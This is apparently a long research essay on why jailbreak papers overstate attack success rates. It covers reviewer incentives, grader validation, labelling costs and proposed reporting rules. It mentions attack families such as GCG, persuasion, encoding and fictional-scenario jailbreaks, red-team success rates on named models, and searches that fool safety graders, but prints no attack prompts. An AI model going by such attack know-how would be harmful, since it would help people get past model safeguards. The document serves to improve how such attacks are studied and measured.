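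ACL 2021's *Reviewing Advice* said that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art. It told reviewers not to accept papers just because the reported results were better, or reject them just because they weren't. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the ACL conferences, now lists criticising a paper for not beating the state of the art as a common problem with reviews. It says a record result is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, and gives similar advice about negative results. Since May 2026, an optional tool has been able to warn reviewers when their draft review criticises a paper for not beating the best result.

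Organisers wouldn't keep repeating this advice if the problem never came up, but the advice doesn't show how common the problem is. The best available count is in *LAZYREVIEW* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025), for which experienced reviewers labelled 500 passages that a language model had picked out of the criticisms in ACL Rolling Review reports from 2022. The most common shortcut was asking for extra experiments without saying why the paper needed them, followed by complaints about too little novelty and about language errors. Complaints that a paper failed to beat the state of the art were not among the top three.

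The labellers agreed with one another only moderately. Purkayastha and colleagues also looked only at reasons for criticising papers, because they expected shortcuts to appear there. Their data therefore miss reviewers who are persuaded by a high score and have nothing to criticise. Those reviewers matter more for inflated ASRs than reviewers who complain about a low score.

The advice from ACL Rolling Review would also protect few attack papers. Under it, missing the state of the art is not a problem if the authors never claimed to reach it. Most papers that propose a jailbreak do claim to beat earlier attacks, so reviewers are entitled to judge them by that claim. The advice instead helps authors who study why an attack works or report that a well-known attack fails.

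### What reviewers can be expected to check

Reviewers can reasonably rely on headline rates if they only want to know whether a new attack improves on an old one. If both attacks face the same prompts, victim model, attempt budget and grader, the one with the higher ASR is probably better, even when the grader is poor. Under the earlier formula, which assumes one response per prompt and constant error rates, the better attack has a higher expected ASR as long as the grader passes a larger share of real successes than of failures. For example, if the grader passes 95% of successes and 20% of failures, attacks that truly work on 40% and 60% of prompts have expected ASRs of 50% and 65%. Both figures are too high and the gap is 15 points instead of 20, but the order is right.

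This defence fails if the attacks had different attempt budgets or if the grader makes different errors on the responses to each attack. A reviewer can spot unequal budgets by reading the paper carefully, but would need the responses and someone to label them to detect unequal grading errors.

Time is also short, and the official figures show it getting shorter. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) calls the situation a reviewing crisis, and the organisation's letter about its May 2026 cycle gives the numbers:

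| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 |
| Qualified area chairs, who oversee the reviews | 1,415 | 1,424 |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 |

Submissions rose by 62% in four months, while the number of reviewers rose by 23%. At three reviews per paper, the average load would have gone from 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per reviewer. The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several submissions, acknowledging that this might reduce review quality. They have since decided to cap the number of papers they review. These figures cover language-processing conferences, but the letter describes the same strain in machine learning.

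A reviewer with five papers to judge will not label 100 jailbreak responses for one of them. At two minutes each, the labeling would take more than three hours, and it would be possible only if the authors had supplied the responses.

Asking whether authors validated their grader takes a minute. The question is nearly always relevant because, as Gao observes, almost every jailbreak paper reports an ASR assigned by an automated grader. ACL Rolling Review already tells reviewers to ask it. Its list of common problems in papers includes using language models as evaluators without enough validation in that particular context. It also includes reporting the best result from an unknown number of trials, and justifying a method only by citing earlier papers that used it. The item about language models doesn't mention keyword lists, but the last item would apply to one borrowed from an earlier paper.

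Reviewers who follow the same guidelines may still hesitate to ask for human labels. They are told that extra experiments are usually optional, and authors can report a reviewer who demands them without a good reason. A reviewer has a good reason to request human labels when the paper claims that the attack obtained harmful help, because that claim depends on the grader being right. The reviewer has to explain this in the review, and a reviewer who doesn't know how badly graders can fail has little reason to think of it.

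## Researchers' accounts of novelty pressure, and the cost of attacks and checks

Peer-review data show how reviewers react to finished papers. Researchers' accounts of their field, and the resources their work takes, also help explain why they write yet another attack and leave its grader unchecked.

### The case against another jailbreak paper

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay for ICLR's 2025 blog track, Rando complains that most new jailbreak papers look the same. He thinks academics have turned jailbreaks into another ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years research teams competed to classify them with slightly fewer errors than the last winner. Rando co-wrote a jailbreak paper himself in 2023.

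He asks researchers to consider, before they start, whether they will find a new vulnerability that helps explain how safeguards fail, or just a better attack on a known one. He doesn't find the better attack very interesting academically. His typical example is a paper that varies a method known to work on certain models and reports a gain of 5%. Many such papers only invent another fictional scenario for the request. He would rather see researchers break a model or defence that its developers claim is robust, or study new kinds of system, such as AI agents.

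Rando cites research on buffer overflows as an example of a healthier field. These flaws let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it. After a famous article explained the attack, he says, researchers did not publish hundreds of variations. The contributions that mattered were fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw or defend against it, such as randomising where a program's code and data sit in memory.

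The analogy is imperfect, because an overflow exploit either gives the attacker control of the program or doesn't, whereas judging a jailbreak requires a grader. Decades of hindsight also make it easier to say which ideas about overflows were fundamentally new, and Rando doesn't count papers in either field. He does point out that researchers still test models with GCG, an attack from 2023, rather than with its slightly improved successors. All eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues compared in October 2026 also date from 2023 or 2024. This suggests that the later variants added little, although researchers may also keep using old attacks because they are well known.

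The essay argues about which papers are worth writing. It has no data on what reviewers accept, and it doesn't claim that reported success rates are false. Researchers could publish marginal attacks and still measure every one correctly. But the essay does suggest how novelty pressure could inflate success rates. If a new attack exploits the same weakness as an old one, a higher ASR may be all that sets the new paper apart. On a test of 50 prompts, a 5-point lead is only two or three prompts, and a stricter grader could easily erase it.

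### Objections to the essay

Rando reports several objections from colleagues, including that authors are bad at judging the impact of their own work, since most people believe the paper they are writing is the one worth writing. He agrees, and suggests asking colleagues and reviewers early. This difficulty also helps explain the appeal of a headline success rate, because authors who can't tell whether their idea is important can still tell whether their rate is higher than the previous one.

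Other colleagues defended incremental work because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando also largely agrees, but would prefer newcomers to work on more promising problems where they can. None of these benefits requires an inflated ASR. A student can learn just as much from a small variation on a known attack if the paper reports that it barely helps, as long as someone will publish that paper.

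Rando accepts that deployed systems are becoming harder to jailbreak, which could be a sign of progress in the field, but gives most of the credit to closed commercial systems with many components. Rando also says that people have still broken every system in some way. Recent figures are consistent with both points. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a simple persuasion attack that gets one try and no feedback. It succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, counting only responses that at least four of five graders called harmful.

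These figures are shares of attempts rather than prompts. With 20 independent tries per prompt, the ASR could reach about 8% on Fable 5 and 80% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade than Fable 5, so newer models are not always more resistant.

### One failure is enough for an attack

Zhang attributes the supply of attack papers to the different standards for attacks and defences. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models less useful. If outcomes are independent, a defence with a 90% chance of withstanding each of 20 attacks has about a 12% chance of withstanding all of them. An attack with a 10% chance of breaking each of 20 models has an 88% chance of breaking at least one.

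Researchers can also claim novelty more easily for attacks, because every new model is another target. The closest parallel Zhang gives is research on whether a given text was in a language model's training data. A review of that area describes a surge of attacks after the GPT models appeared, many of them poorly evaluated. Zhang thinks defences carry less prestige because people expect someone to break them eventually. Defences can also cost far more than attacks, since researchers can demonstrate some attacks with ordinary laboratory equipment but need new hardware to fix them. Companies often keep their own defences secret, which may explain part of the imbalance in the literature.

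This argument explains why there are so many attack papers better than it explains why their ASRs are inflated. If one failure were enough to publish, researchers could report a single convincing example and would gain little from raising the rate from 60% to 90%. The pressure to raise the rate comes later, once everyone knows that the models can fail and researchers need another reason to publish. The unequal standards that Zhang describes may draw researchers into attack work, where the contest that Rando describes then rewards higher rates.

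Zhang also raises the strongest objection to his own position. Researchers can't defend a system until they know how it fails, so a young field may need more attacks than defences, and premature defences could mislead people. Attack research also sometimes shows that a threat is smaller than earlier papers suggested. He answers that researchers have already spent years studying several areas of AI security, and that the gap between attacks and defences widened as the field grew, when it should have narrowed.

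That answer is weak for jailbreaks because the gap in his data grew mainly from 2017 to 2022, before most jailbreak papers existed, and he warns that his counts for later years are incomplete. He also concedes that some areas may still need more attacks. By Rando's test, jailbreak research needs more work on AI agents and very little on fictional scenarios.

Zhang's claims about incentives, like Rando's, are arguments. He counted papers and inferred the incentives from the imbalance, but he found slightly more defence papers at the conferences that publish much of the jailbreak research.

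### What researchers say when someone asks them

Nobody appears to have surveyed jailbreak researchers about why they chose a grader or left it unchecked. The nearest evidence is indirect. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists about public rankings of language models. The three who worked on language processing felt pressure to compare their results with the state of the art. The four who worked on human–computer interaction or on systems and privacy reported none.

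The difference suggests that the pressure comes more from a research community's customs than from personal ambition. Jailbreak authors publish in both language-processing and security venues, so they may feel it to different degrees. Nearly all the participants distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. A reviewer could likewise doubt an ASR of 95% and still be swayed by it. But the sample was very small, with six students and two postdoctoral researchers recruited through one university and its contacts, and none of the interviews was about jailbreaks.

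For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate sets of test prompts for language models. Their motives included studying jailbreaks that people use in practice and filling technical or regulatory gaps. Neither of the study's research questions concerned publication, so it can't show how much publication matters alongside these motives.

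Other accounts come from position papers about machine learning in general. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that researchers rarely re-implement and compare existing methods because a new method gives them a much better chance of publication. According to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), publication pressure rewards bold claims, and authors who hedge are at a disadvantage because conferences do not penalise claims that go beyond the evidence. Several groups have made the same complaint separately, which makes it more believable, but they may all be repeating what their colleagues say.

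A survey of attack authors could ask whether they considered human labels, why they decided against them, and how many graders they tried. It would have to be anonymous, and even then few would admit to choosing a grader for its high scores. Answers about cost and awareness would be more reliable.

### What an attack and a check cost

In 2024, Souly and colleagues reported that they could run a dozen existing attacks on all 313 of their forbidden prompts and grade the 3,756 responses in about 15 minutes, for less than $1, using a small commercial model. They also paid five people to rate responses until a $2,500 budget ran out. This bought labels for 1,361 responses, at about $1.84 per response, or 37 cents per rating.

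| Task | Approximate cost at these rates |
|---|---|
| Run and grade 12 attacks on 313 prompts | Under $1 |
| Label 200 responses, one person each | $73 |
| Label 200 responses, five people each | $370 |
| Label all 3,756 responses, five people each | $6,900 |

For the price of labelling 200 responses, a team could run and grade more than 4,000 variants of an attack.

That comparison makes the attacks look cheaper than they are, because the $1 doesn't include the work of inventing them. Some attacks also take far more computing than others. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG tried up to 128,000 candidates to produce a single string. Prices have also changed since 2024, and a larger victim model would cost more to run. But a team that rewords a known attack pays close to $1 each time.

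Authors don't need to label everything. Suppose a team spends its $370 on labelling 200 responses that the grader passed, and the labellers accept 160 of them. The estimated precision is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which is easily accurate enough to expose a keyword list that passes mostly nonsense. To estimate recall, the team would also have to label some responses that the grader rejected.

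A sum of $370 is small for a funded laboratory, though perhaps not for a student working alone. The cost rises if the team labels a separate sample for each combination of attack and victim model, since there is evidence that grading errors differ between attacks and between models. With five attacks and four models, labelling 200 responses for each of the 20 combinations would cost about $7,300. Souly and colleagues ran out of money after labelling a third of their 4,080 possible responses.

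Besides paying for the labels, researchers have to recruit labellers, write instructions and expose people to unpleasant material, often shortly before a deadline. The labels may also lower the headline rate, and losing a publication would hurt the researchers far more than spending $370.

Gao shows that a useful check can cost almost nothing. He compared graders using existing human labels and one free graphics processor, with no outside funding. He compressed the HarmBench classifier to fit on that processor, and the compressed version agreed with the original on 98.7% of the responses. For another part of the study, two annotators, one of them a volunteer, labelled 80 responses. A team that wants to know whether its grader is very unreliable could do the same in a few days.

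Human labels reused from earlier work can't show how a grader handles a new attack, but they can rule out the worst graders. The cost of new human labels is therefore a poor reason to use a keyword list without checking it.

Some omissions take even less work to fix. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes measures that require only fuller reporting of settings researchers have already tested. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* makes a similar point about machine learning in general, and concludes that the barrier is mainly institutional because better practice requires no new experiments. That conclusion goes a little too far. Authors may leave out information they already have because it weakens their claim, or just because they are copying the format of earlier papers.

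### AI systems make attacks cheaper still

AI systems have helped run jailbreaks for years, for example by rewriting requests, and more recently they have begun doing much of the programming too. Fang and colleagues had AI agents write the code for their 30 reproductions. One model planned the work, another wrote the code, and a third checked it against the plan. Each reproduction took 28.2 minutes on average, and 82% of runs finished within an hour. For eight attacks, the agents had no official code and worked from the paper alone.

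The agents can now get an existing attack working in half an hour, a step an author usually has to complete before varying the attack. They did not invent any attacks.

Expertise may also matter less than it used to. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared attacks that experts assembled from a pool of known techniques with random combinations from the same pool. The experts' combinations had higher average success rates on every model. But on the two most vulnerable models, the random and expert attacks succeeded in much the same subject areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten pairs of model and subject. The experts had mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that a random search also found.

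This is useful evidence for Rando's test. If random combinations expose the same weaknesses, a new combination with a higher ASR probably hasn't revealed a new vulnerability. A team can also generate many candidates without understanding much about why any of them works.

Cheaper programming also helps with checking. Gao used an AI assistant to implement his experiments, and Fang and colleagues' system makes it easier to compare a new attack fairly with older ones. A language model can also label responses for almost nothing, but researchers still need human labels to test its accuracy. As attacks and automatic grading get cheaper, human validation will take up a growing share of the cost of a careful paper.

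### Perhaps the tools were missing

Souly and colleagues blame exaggerated success rates on the lack of a standard benchmark, and their data support this explanation more than they mention. Of the six earlier automatic graders they compared with human ratings, five scored responses too high on average and one scored them too low. A team with no interest in the result that picked one of the six at random would have had a five-in-six chance of inflating its ASR, so pressure from reviewers isn't needed to explain errors in that direction.

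Incentives might still explain why the available graders were so lenient, since teams could have dropped graders that gave disappointing results. They might also explain why nobody built a good benchmark sooner, if new methods are easier to publish than comparisons of old ones. But several groups released better benchmarks in 2024, and leading conferences accepted them, including HarmBench at ICML and the benchmark by Souly and colleagues in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track.

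A stronger objection is that authors could always have asked people to label some responses, as many did. But researchers don't adopt a good method just because it is available. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* describes a similar case in machine learning, where a 2006 paper explained the need for proper statistical comparisons and unsupported claims are still common twenty years later.

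Shared tools also leave some problems unsolved. HarmBench recommended fixing the length of the victim model's responses because it found that longer responses lowered the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the extra text made harmful responses harmless, and suspect that the grader's error rate changed with length. Fixing the length would make results more comparable but would not make the grader more accurate. Souly and colleagues have not tested how accurate their grader remains when an attack searches for responses that score well on it. If many teams tune their attacks to the same grader, its scores could become inflated again.

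### How practice should have changed after 2024

The new benchmarks make it possible to compare these explanations, because they predict different changes in how researchers work:

| Practice | If authors lacked tools | If incentives sustain inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a grader | Most teams adopt a validated one | Teams favour whichever gives their attack a high ASR |
| Labelling the paper's own responses | More teams do it, using shared instructions | Teams do it mainly when reviewers insist |
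| Attempt budgets | Comparisons become more equal | New attacks keep larger budgets than old ones |
| Reporting every setting tested | Spreads, since it costs almost nothing | Remains rare |
| Attack and defence papers | Both become more accurate | Attack papers still report high ASRs, defence papers low ones |

If cost were the main obstacle, teams would use the free graders but skip human labels, and better-funded laboratories would validate more often. If habit were the main obstacle, researchers would keep using old graders alongside new ones for as long as they wanted to compare their results with earlier papers.

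Practice looks mixed so far. Keyword matching seems to have declined, but no validated grader has become standard, which doesn't fully match either explanation's predictions. Individual papers do behave as the missing-tools explanation predicts. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) uses prompts from the benchmark by Souly and colleagues to study attacks that hide a request in an image. The paper compared its grader with human labels and found 80% agreement. It also checked whether the grader's errors could change its conclusions, and found that they didn't. These checks were sensible because Souly and colleagues had warned that their benchmark might not suit models that process images.

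That paper examines why known attacks work and proposes no new one, so its authors had less to lose from an accurate grader. Papers that propose new attacks would provide a better test. Researchers could collect the saved responses from 100 of them and grade all the responses with the same four common graders. If authors had chosen among the four at random, the grader used in the paper would give the highest success rate in about 25 cases, give or take nine. A count of 50 would show that the choice was related to the result.

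It would not by itself show that authors chose the grader because it was lenient, since a popular grader could happen to be lenient. Repeating the exercise on defence papers, where authors benefit from a strict grader, would help distinguish between these explanations.

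## Proposed reporting rules and the evidence that such rules work

Researchers who study jailbreak measurement have recommended most of what a reporting standard would need, but their recommendations are scattered across papers and nobody has to follow them. A conference could make following them a condition of acceptance. There is much less evidence on whether that would reduce inflated success rates.

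### What a paper would have to report

A reporting standard has to start with the definition of success, because every later number depends on it. Nguyen and colleagues list four things authors might mean by success: the response breaks a policy, the model doesn't refuse, the response gives useful help, or someone has shown that the task can be completed. Different harms need different definitions. Dangerous instructions may have to be correct and usable to count, but a harassing message can do harm as soon as the model writes it. Chouldechova and colleagues would also have authors check that complying with each prompt would meet the definition.

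Authors would then have people label a sample of responses from the same study and report the grader's precision and recall. Gao recommends that any paper reporting an ASR do this and also report a second ASR corrected for precision. Chouldechova and colleagues want the grader's accuracy broken down by victim model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues add that authors should say who labelled the responses, how they chose the sample, and whether the labellers knew which attack or model had produced each response. Without these details, a team could pick easy responses or label its own attack generously, and then report high precision.

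They also suggest labelling cases where graders disagree, in addition to a representative sample. These cases help to find a grader's weak points, but authors should leave them out when estimating precision, because a sample full of hard cases would make the grader look worse than it is.

An invented study of 500 prompts shows what a complete report might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | The response gives specific, correct help with the request |
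| Attempt budget | One response per prompt |
| Raw ASR | 80% (400 of 500 prompts) |
| Precision | 0.60 (labellers accept 60 of 100 passing responses) |
| ASR corrected for precision | 48% |
| Recall | 0.96 (labellers find 5 successes among 50 rejected responses) |
| ASR corrected for precision and recall | 50% |
| Same prompts without the attack | 10% raw, 6% corrected for precision |
| Raw ASR across 12 settings | Best 80%, mean 45%, at least one setting succeeds on 92% |
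| Records | Responses, verdicts and labels, available to approved researchers |

The no-attack baseline shows how much the attack itself contributes. Nguyen and colleagues propose sending each unchanged prompt once, and then as many times as the attack is allowed to try. In their results for Vicuna, the ASR was already 24% with one response per prompt and no attack, according to the prompted grader. Placing the request in a story raised it only to 32%, and PAIR, which could draw up to nine responses, reached 34%. Reporting only the 34% would credit the attack with many successes that a plain request could also have produced.

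Weak baselines are common elsewhere in machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids and related problems. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline.

For attacks with many settings, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes reporting the ASR of every setting tested and the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeded. It adds a summary figure, the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

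$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

A VSM of 0 means all settings work equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one scores far above the average. The VSM is 0.80 for the encoding attack on Mistral-7B, where the best of 36 settings scored 81% and the mean was 15.9%.

Authors could easily improve their VSM by leaving out weak settings. The six settings in the strongest group on Mistral-7B had a mean ASR of 65.7%. A team that reported only those six would have a VSM of 0.19 for the same attack and headline rate. To prevent this, a rule would have to make teams report every setting they tried, including those they abandoned, and outsiders could hardly verify that they had.

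*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes that researchers keep reporting the best attack success rate, since it shows what an attacker could achieve with one setting. They would also have to publish the result for each prompt, because averages don't show how often different settings succeed on the same prompts.

Saved records also help readers correct mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives 1,437 of its labelled responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but describes these as 78% and 22% of the total, which is the wrong way round. All of these responses had passed a grader, so the harmful share is that grader's precision on the sample. For a raw ASR of 80%, the two percentages would give corrected rates of about 62% and 17%. The paper also reports that more harmful ratings were rarer, so the harmful share is probably 22%. Readers can check this by counting the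 labels in the released data.

### What the correction leaves out

Gao and the researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* correct an ASR in the same way:

$$\text{corrected ASR} = \text{ASR} \times \text{precision} = 0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48$$

In the invented study, the 48% success rate leaves out successes that the grader missed. Labellers found real successes in a tenth of the rejected responses they read, which suggests ten among all 100 rejected responses and raises the rate to 50%. Without those labels, researchers could only have placed the true rate between 48% and 68%.

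The estimate's margin of error also depends on how many responses people label. With 100 labels, a precision of 0.60 has a margin of nearly 10 points, so the 48% estimate has a margin of about 8 points. That is enough to show that 80% was too high, but too rough to rank two similar attacks.

A rule that required only the precision correction would favour defence papers, because the correction can only lower an attack success rate. Suppose a grader with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50 marks an attack on a protected model as successful for 10% of prompts. Multiplying by precision gives 6%, but dividing that by recall gives the true rate of 12%. Reporting recall is therefore at least as important for defence papers as reporting precision is for attack papers.

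The correction needs more care when an attack can try each prompt several times. If every successful prompt in the invented study had three passing responses, each with an independent 60% chance of being real, then about 94% of those prompts would have at least one real success, and the corrected ASR would be about 75% rather than 48%.

The correction can also leave the ASR too high. Suppose that half of a study's prompts are so easy that every response is a real success, and the grader always passes these responses. The other half never produce a real success, but the grader wrongly passes 5% of their responses. After 20 independent attempts per prompt, the ASR is about 82%. Nearly all the passing responses come from the easy prompts, so a random sample of them would show a precision of 95%, and the corrected ASR would be 78%. The true rate is 50%, and about 32% of all prompts count as successes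 only because of grading errors.

Authors can avoid both mistakes by validating prompts instead of individual responses. They would randomly sample the prompts counted as successes and have people read each prompt's passing responses until they find a real success or have read them all. A prompt would count as a real success if it has at least one. In the last example, this would give a precision of 61% and the correct ASR. This method takes more labelling when prompts have many passing responses.

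### Ways to enforce a standard

Shared benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench are the mildest option. Using them is voluntary, and a team can do so without having anyone label the responses it collects. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* points out that HarmBench does not address which of an attack's settings to report.

Conference checklists reach more people. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit its checklist before they are reviewed, but the answers matter much less. NeurIPS (2026) still tells reviewers in its main-track handbook that a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that openness about limitations should generally count in authors' favour.

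This policy protects honest answers, since authors who expect a "no" to get their paper rejected have a reason to write "yes". It also limits what a new question about graders could achieve. More authors would disclose that their grader was unvalidated, but they could still report the same headline rate.

A stricter version could limit what authors can claim without human labels. They could still publish, but the abstract would have to say, for example, that an unvalidated grader scored responses to 80% of prompts as successful. Authors could say that the attack obtained harmful help on 80% of prompts only if human labels supported that claim. Reviewers would also see the warning, since they read abstracts when they choose papers.

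A validation rule at NeurIPS would have to apply when authors submit. They can describe new results in their replies to reviewers, but they can't revise the paper during that period, and reviewers are supposed to judge the original submission. At ICLR, authors can revise the paper during the discussion, so the rule could also apply then.

A checklist question used at one conference may spread to others, whether or not it works well. NeurIPS (2021) drew on an earlier machine learning reproducibility checklist for its own, in some cases copying the exact wording. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is in turn largely based on the NeurIPS checklist.

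Artifact review, which takes more work, has a separate group examine the code and data behind a paper. Security conferences such as USENIX Security use it. For a jailbreak paper, the group could confirm that the responses exist, recalculate the ASR and check the grader's precision against the human labels. Rerunning the code would not be enough, because a lenient grader would repeat its errors.

NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code and data but doesn't require it. Size shouldn't be much of an obstacle, since the size limit is 100 MB and 20,000 responses of 3 kilobytes each take up about 60 MB before compression.

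Journals can judge papers by whether the evidence supports their claims, as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) does. A TMLR reviewer could accept a jailbreak paper with no human labels if the authors changed the claim from "harmful help" to "no refusal". The ASR would still be 80%, but it would no longer be inflated because the paper would claim only that the model didn't refuse.

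Authors may worry that fewer people notice a journal paper than a conference paper. Conferences have begun to reduce that disadvantage by inviting journal authors to present their papers. The NeurIPS (2026) Journal Track features 88 papers, 64 of them from TMLR.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so the headline success rate cannot affect the decision. A jailbreak team could develop its attack on practice prompts and then submit a plan that fixed the final prompts, victim model, attempt budget, grader and labelling procedure. Once the journal had accepted the plan, trying another ten variants of the attack would not improve the paper's chances at that journal.

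The format would protect against lucky scores better than against bad graders. Deciding before seeing the results would remove the inflation that comes from accepting only high scores, but if reviewers approved a lenient keyword list, its false positives would remain. A company might also update or withdraw the victim model while reviewers were reading the plan. Reviewers would also have to decide whether an attack was interesting before anyone knew if it worked.

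The last option is to reward people for correcting papers after publication. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but it would exclude many refutations because a result there must be surprising, change how researchers approach an important question, and include deeper analysis than a report of a failed experiment.

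A paper showing that an obscure attack's success rate falls from 80% to 48% after human labelling probably wouldn't qualify, because readers already know that such drops happen. Each correction looks less original as the problem becomes better known. A separate track could accept corrections without requiring them to be surprising.

Refutations would need to meet the same standard as the papers they criticise. Someone who wanted to discredit an attack could choose a grader that misses most successes, like two of the prompted models in Gao's test. A failed reproduction can also be hard to interpret. Lee separates flawed experiments from sound experiments with negative results, and adds a third category for cases where nobody can tell which occurred. A jailbreak that another team fails to reproduce may belong in the third category until the original team has checked the code.

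### Whether similar rules have worked elsewhere

No trial has tested a reporting standard on jailbreak papers, so the evidence has to come from other fields. It covers both whether a rule leads authors to report their methods more fully and whether it makes the reported results less inflated. A paper could improve only its reporting of methods, for example by stating a precision of 0.60 in its appendix while still reporting an 80% success rate in its abstract.

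*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* describes the three parts of the reproducibility programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019: a code submission policy, a challenge in which community members tried to reproduce papers, and a reproducibility checklist that authors completed when they submitted. Because all three began together, a comparison with the previous year could not show how much the checklist contributed to any improvement in papers. Code sharing is the easiest result to count, but it provides little evidence about whether a grader is right.

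Medicine has used reporting checklists for longer. CONSORT, the best known, sets out what a report of a randomised trial should contain, such as the method of assigning patients to treatments. Researchers can count how many reports include each item before and after a journal adopts the checklist. An increase would show reporting had become more complete. To learn whether the checklist also reduced exaggeration, they would need to compare the reported treatment effects with more reliable estimates of the same effects.

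Registered reports provide the most relevant numbers, because the format changes which results reach publication. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers, and recorded whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each.

| Type of paper | Papers | First hypothesis supported |
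|---|---|---|
| Standard | 152 | 96% |
| Registered report | 71 | 44% |

The difference is 52 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12, so chance can't explain it. But researchers chose their own format, and those who chose registered reports may have been more careful, or may have used the format for hypotheses they already doubted. Scheel and colleagues discuss several explanations and consider it plausible that less publication bias or fewer false positives contributed to the difference.

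A rough calculation suggests that unpublished studies alone do not account for the whole gap. Lee cites research on experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which about two-thirds of null results were never written up. Suppose 44% of all tested hypotheses were supported, and journals published every positive result and a third of the negative ones. About 70% of published results would then be positive. For that share to reach 96%, about 97% of negative results would have to go unpublished or turn into positive ones. Journals may reject many of the negative results that researchers do write up, and researchers may adjust their analyses until a result turns positive. The two formats may also attract different hypotheses.

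Even if the registered report format caused most of the difference, it might change jailbreak papers less. Psychology papers in this study were counted as having a positive result or not, whereas an attack can work and still have its ASR inflated by 30 points. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks would be the share of papers whose attack clearly beats the no-attack baseline. Registered reports could lower that share without correcting grading errors in the papers whose attacks still beat the baseline.

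The fall from 96% to 44% is still the best evidence that changing when reviewers see the results can change what gets published. It is much stronger evidence for registered reports than for checklists, because reviewers can still prefer higher success rates when a checklist is used.

NeurIPS could run a better test of such rules. Its programme chairs run randomised experiments on the review process each year, with approval from an ethics board. They could require a random half of the teams submitting jailbreak attacks to use validated graders, then have independent people label responses from all the papers, both accepted and rejected. The difference between each paper's headline success rate and its independently labelled rate would measure inflation directly.

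If inflation varied between papers with a standard deviation of 20 points, such a trial would need about 63 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point reduction. Labelling 200 responses from each of the 126 papers would cost about $46,000 at the price that Souly and colleagues paid. The organisers would have to tell authors in one group about the requirement early enough for them to act on it. Authors in the other group might hear about it and start labelling too, which would make the rule look less effective than it was.

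### Objections to a mandatory standard

If a standard named one official grader, researchers would have an incentive to tune their attacks to it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has some evidence of this. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the grader JailJudge ranked harmful responses above harmless ones most reliably for the GCG attack (64% of the time) and least reliably for a version of GCG that uses a grader's verdicts to guide its search (48%). This comparison covers only one victim model, and the study doesn't show that the grader's feedback caused the difference.

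Gao tested whether someone could deliberately manipulate a grader. He took 30 harmful responses that the HarmBench classifier had graded correctly and with confidence. An automated search with access to the classifier's parameters changed 21 of the verdicts to harmless, although the harmful text was still there. These errors would lower an attack success rate, so they would benefit researchers who publish defences. Gao didn't test whether the same kind of search could get harmless responses graded as harmful.

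The objection is a good reason not to make a particular grader compulsory. A standard could instead require human validation and leave the choice of grader open. Nguyen and colleagues also advise using one grader to guide the attack and, where possible, a different one to score the final result. It is harder to tune an attack against people than against a fixed program, though people also make mistakes. Two annotators who checked 80 of the manipulated responses in Gao's study disagreed on five, and in two of those cases reassuring wording had misled one of them.

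Standards can also become outdated as models change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes with a set of 971 responses that are especially hard for existing graders to judge, which developers can use to test new graders. But the responses come from models that newer ones had already surpassed when the paper appeared. Definitions of success can become outdated too. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question whether refusing a request is the same as being safe, and a company may change the policy that forbade a prompt.

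Human labels from the same study largely avoid the first problem because they test the grader on the responses it has to judge. Authors would still need to record the versions of the victim model and grader. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an earlier validation doesn't automatically carry over when someone replaces the model behind a grader. The list of prompts and the definition of success would also need a date and regular review.

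Small research groups might struggle to comply. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't meet the standard they propose. For example, nobody independently validated their prompted grader. NeurIPS also requires authors who hire labellers to pay at least the local minimum hourly rate for contract work and to follow their institution's procedures for research with human participants.

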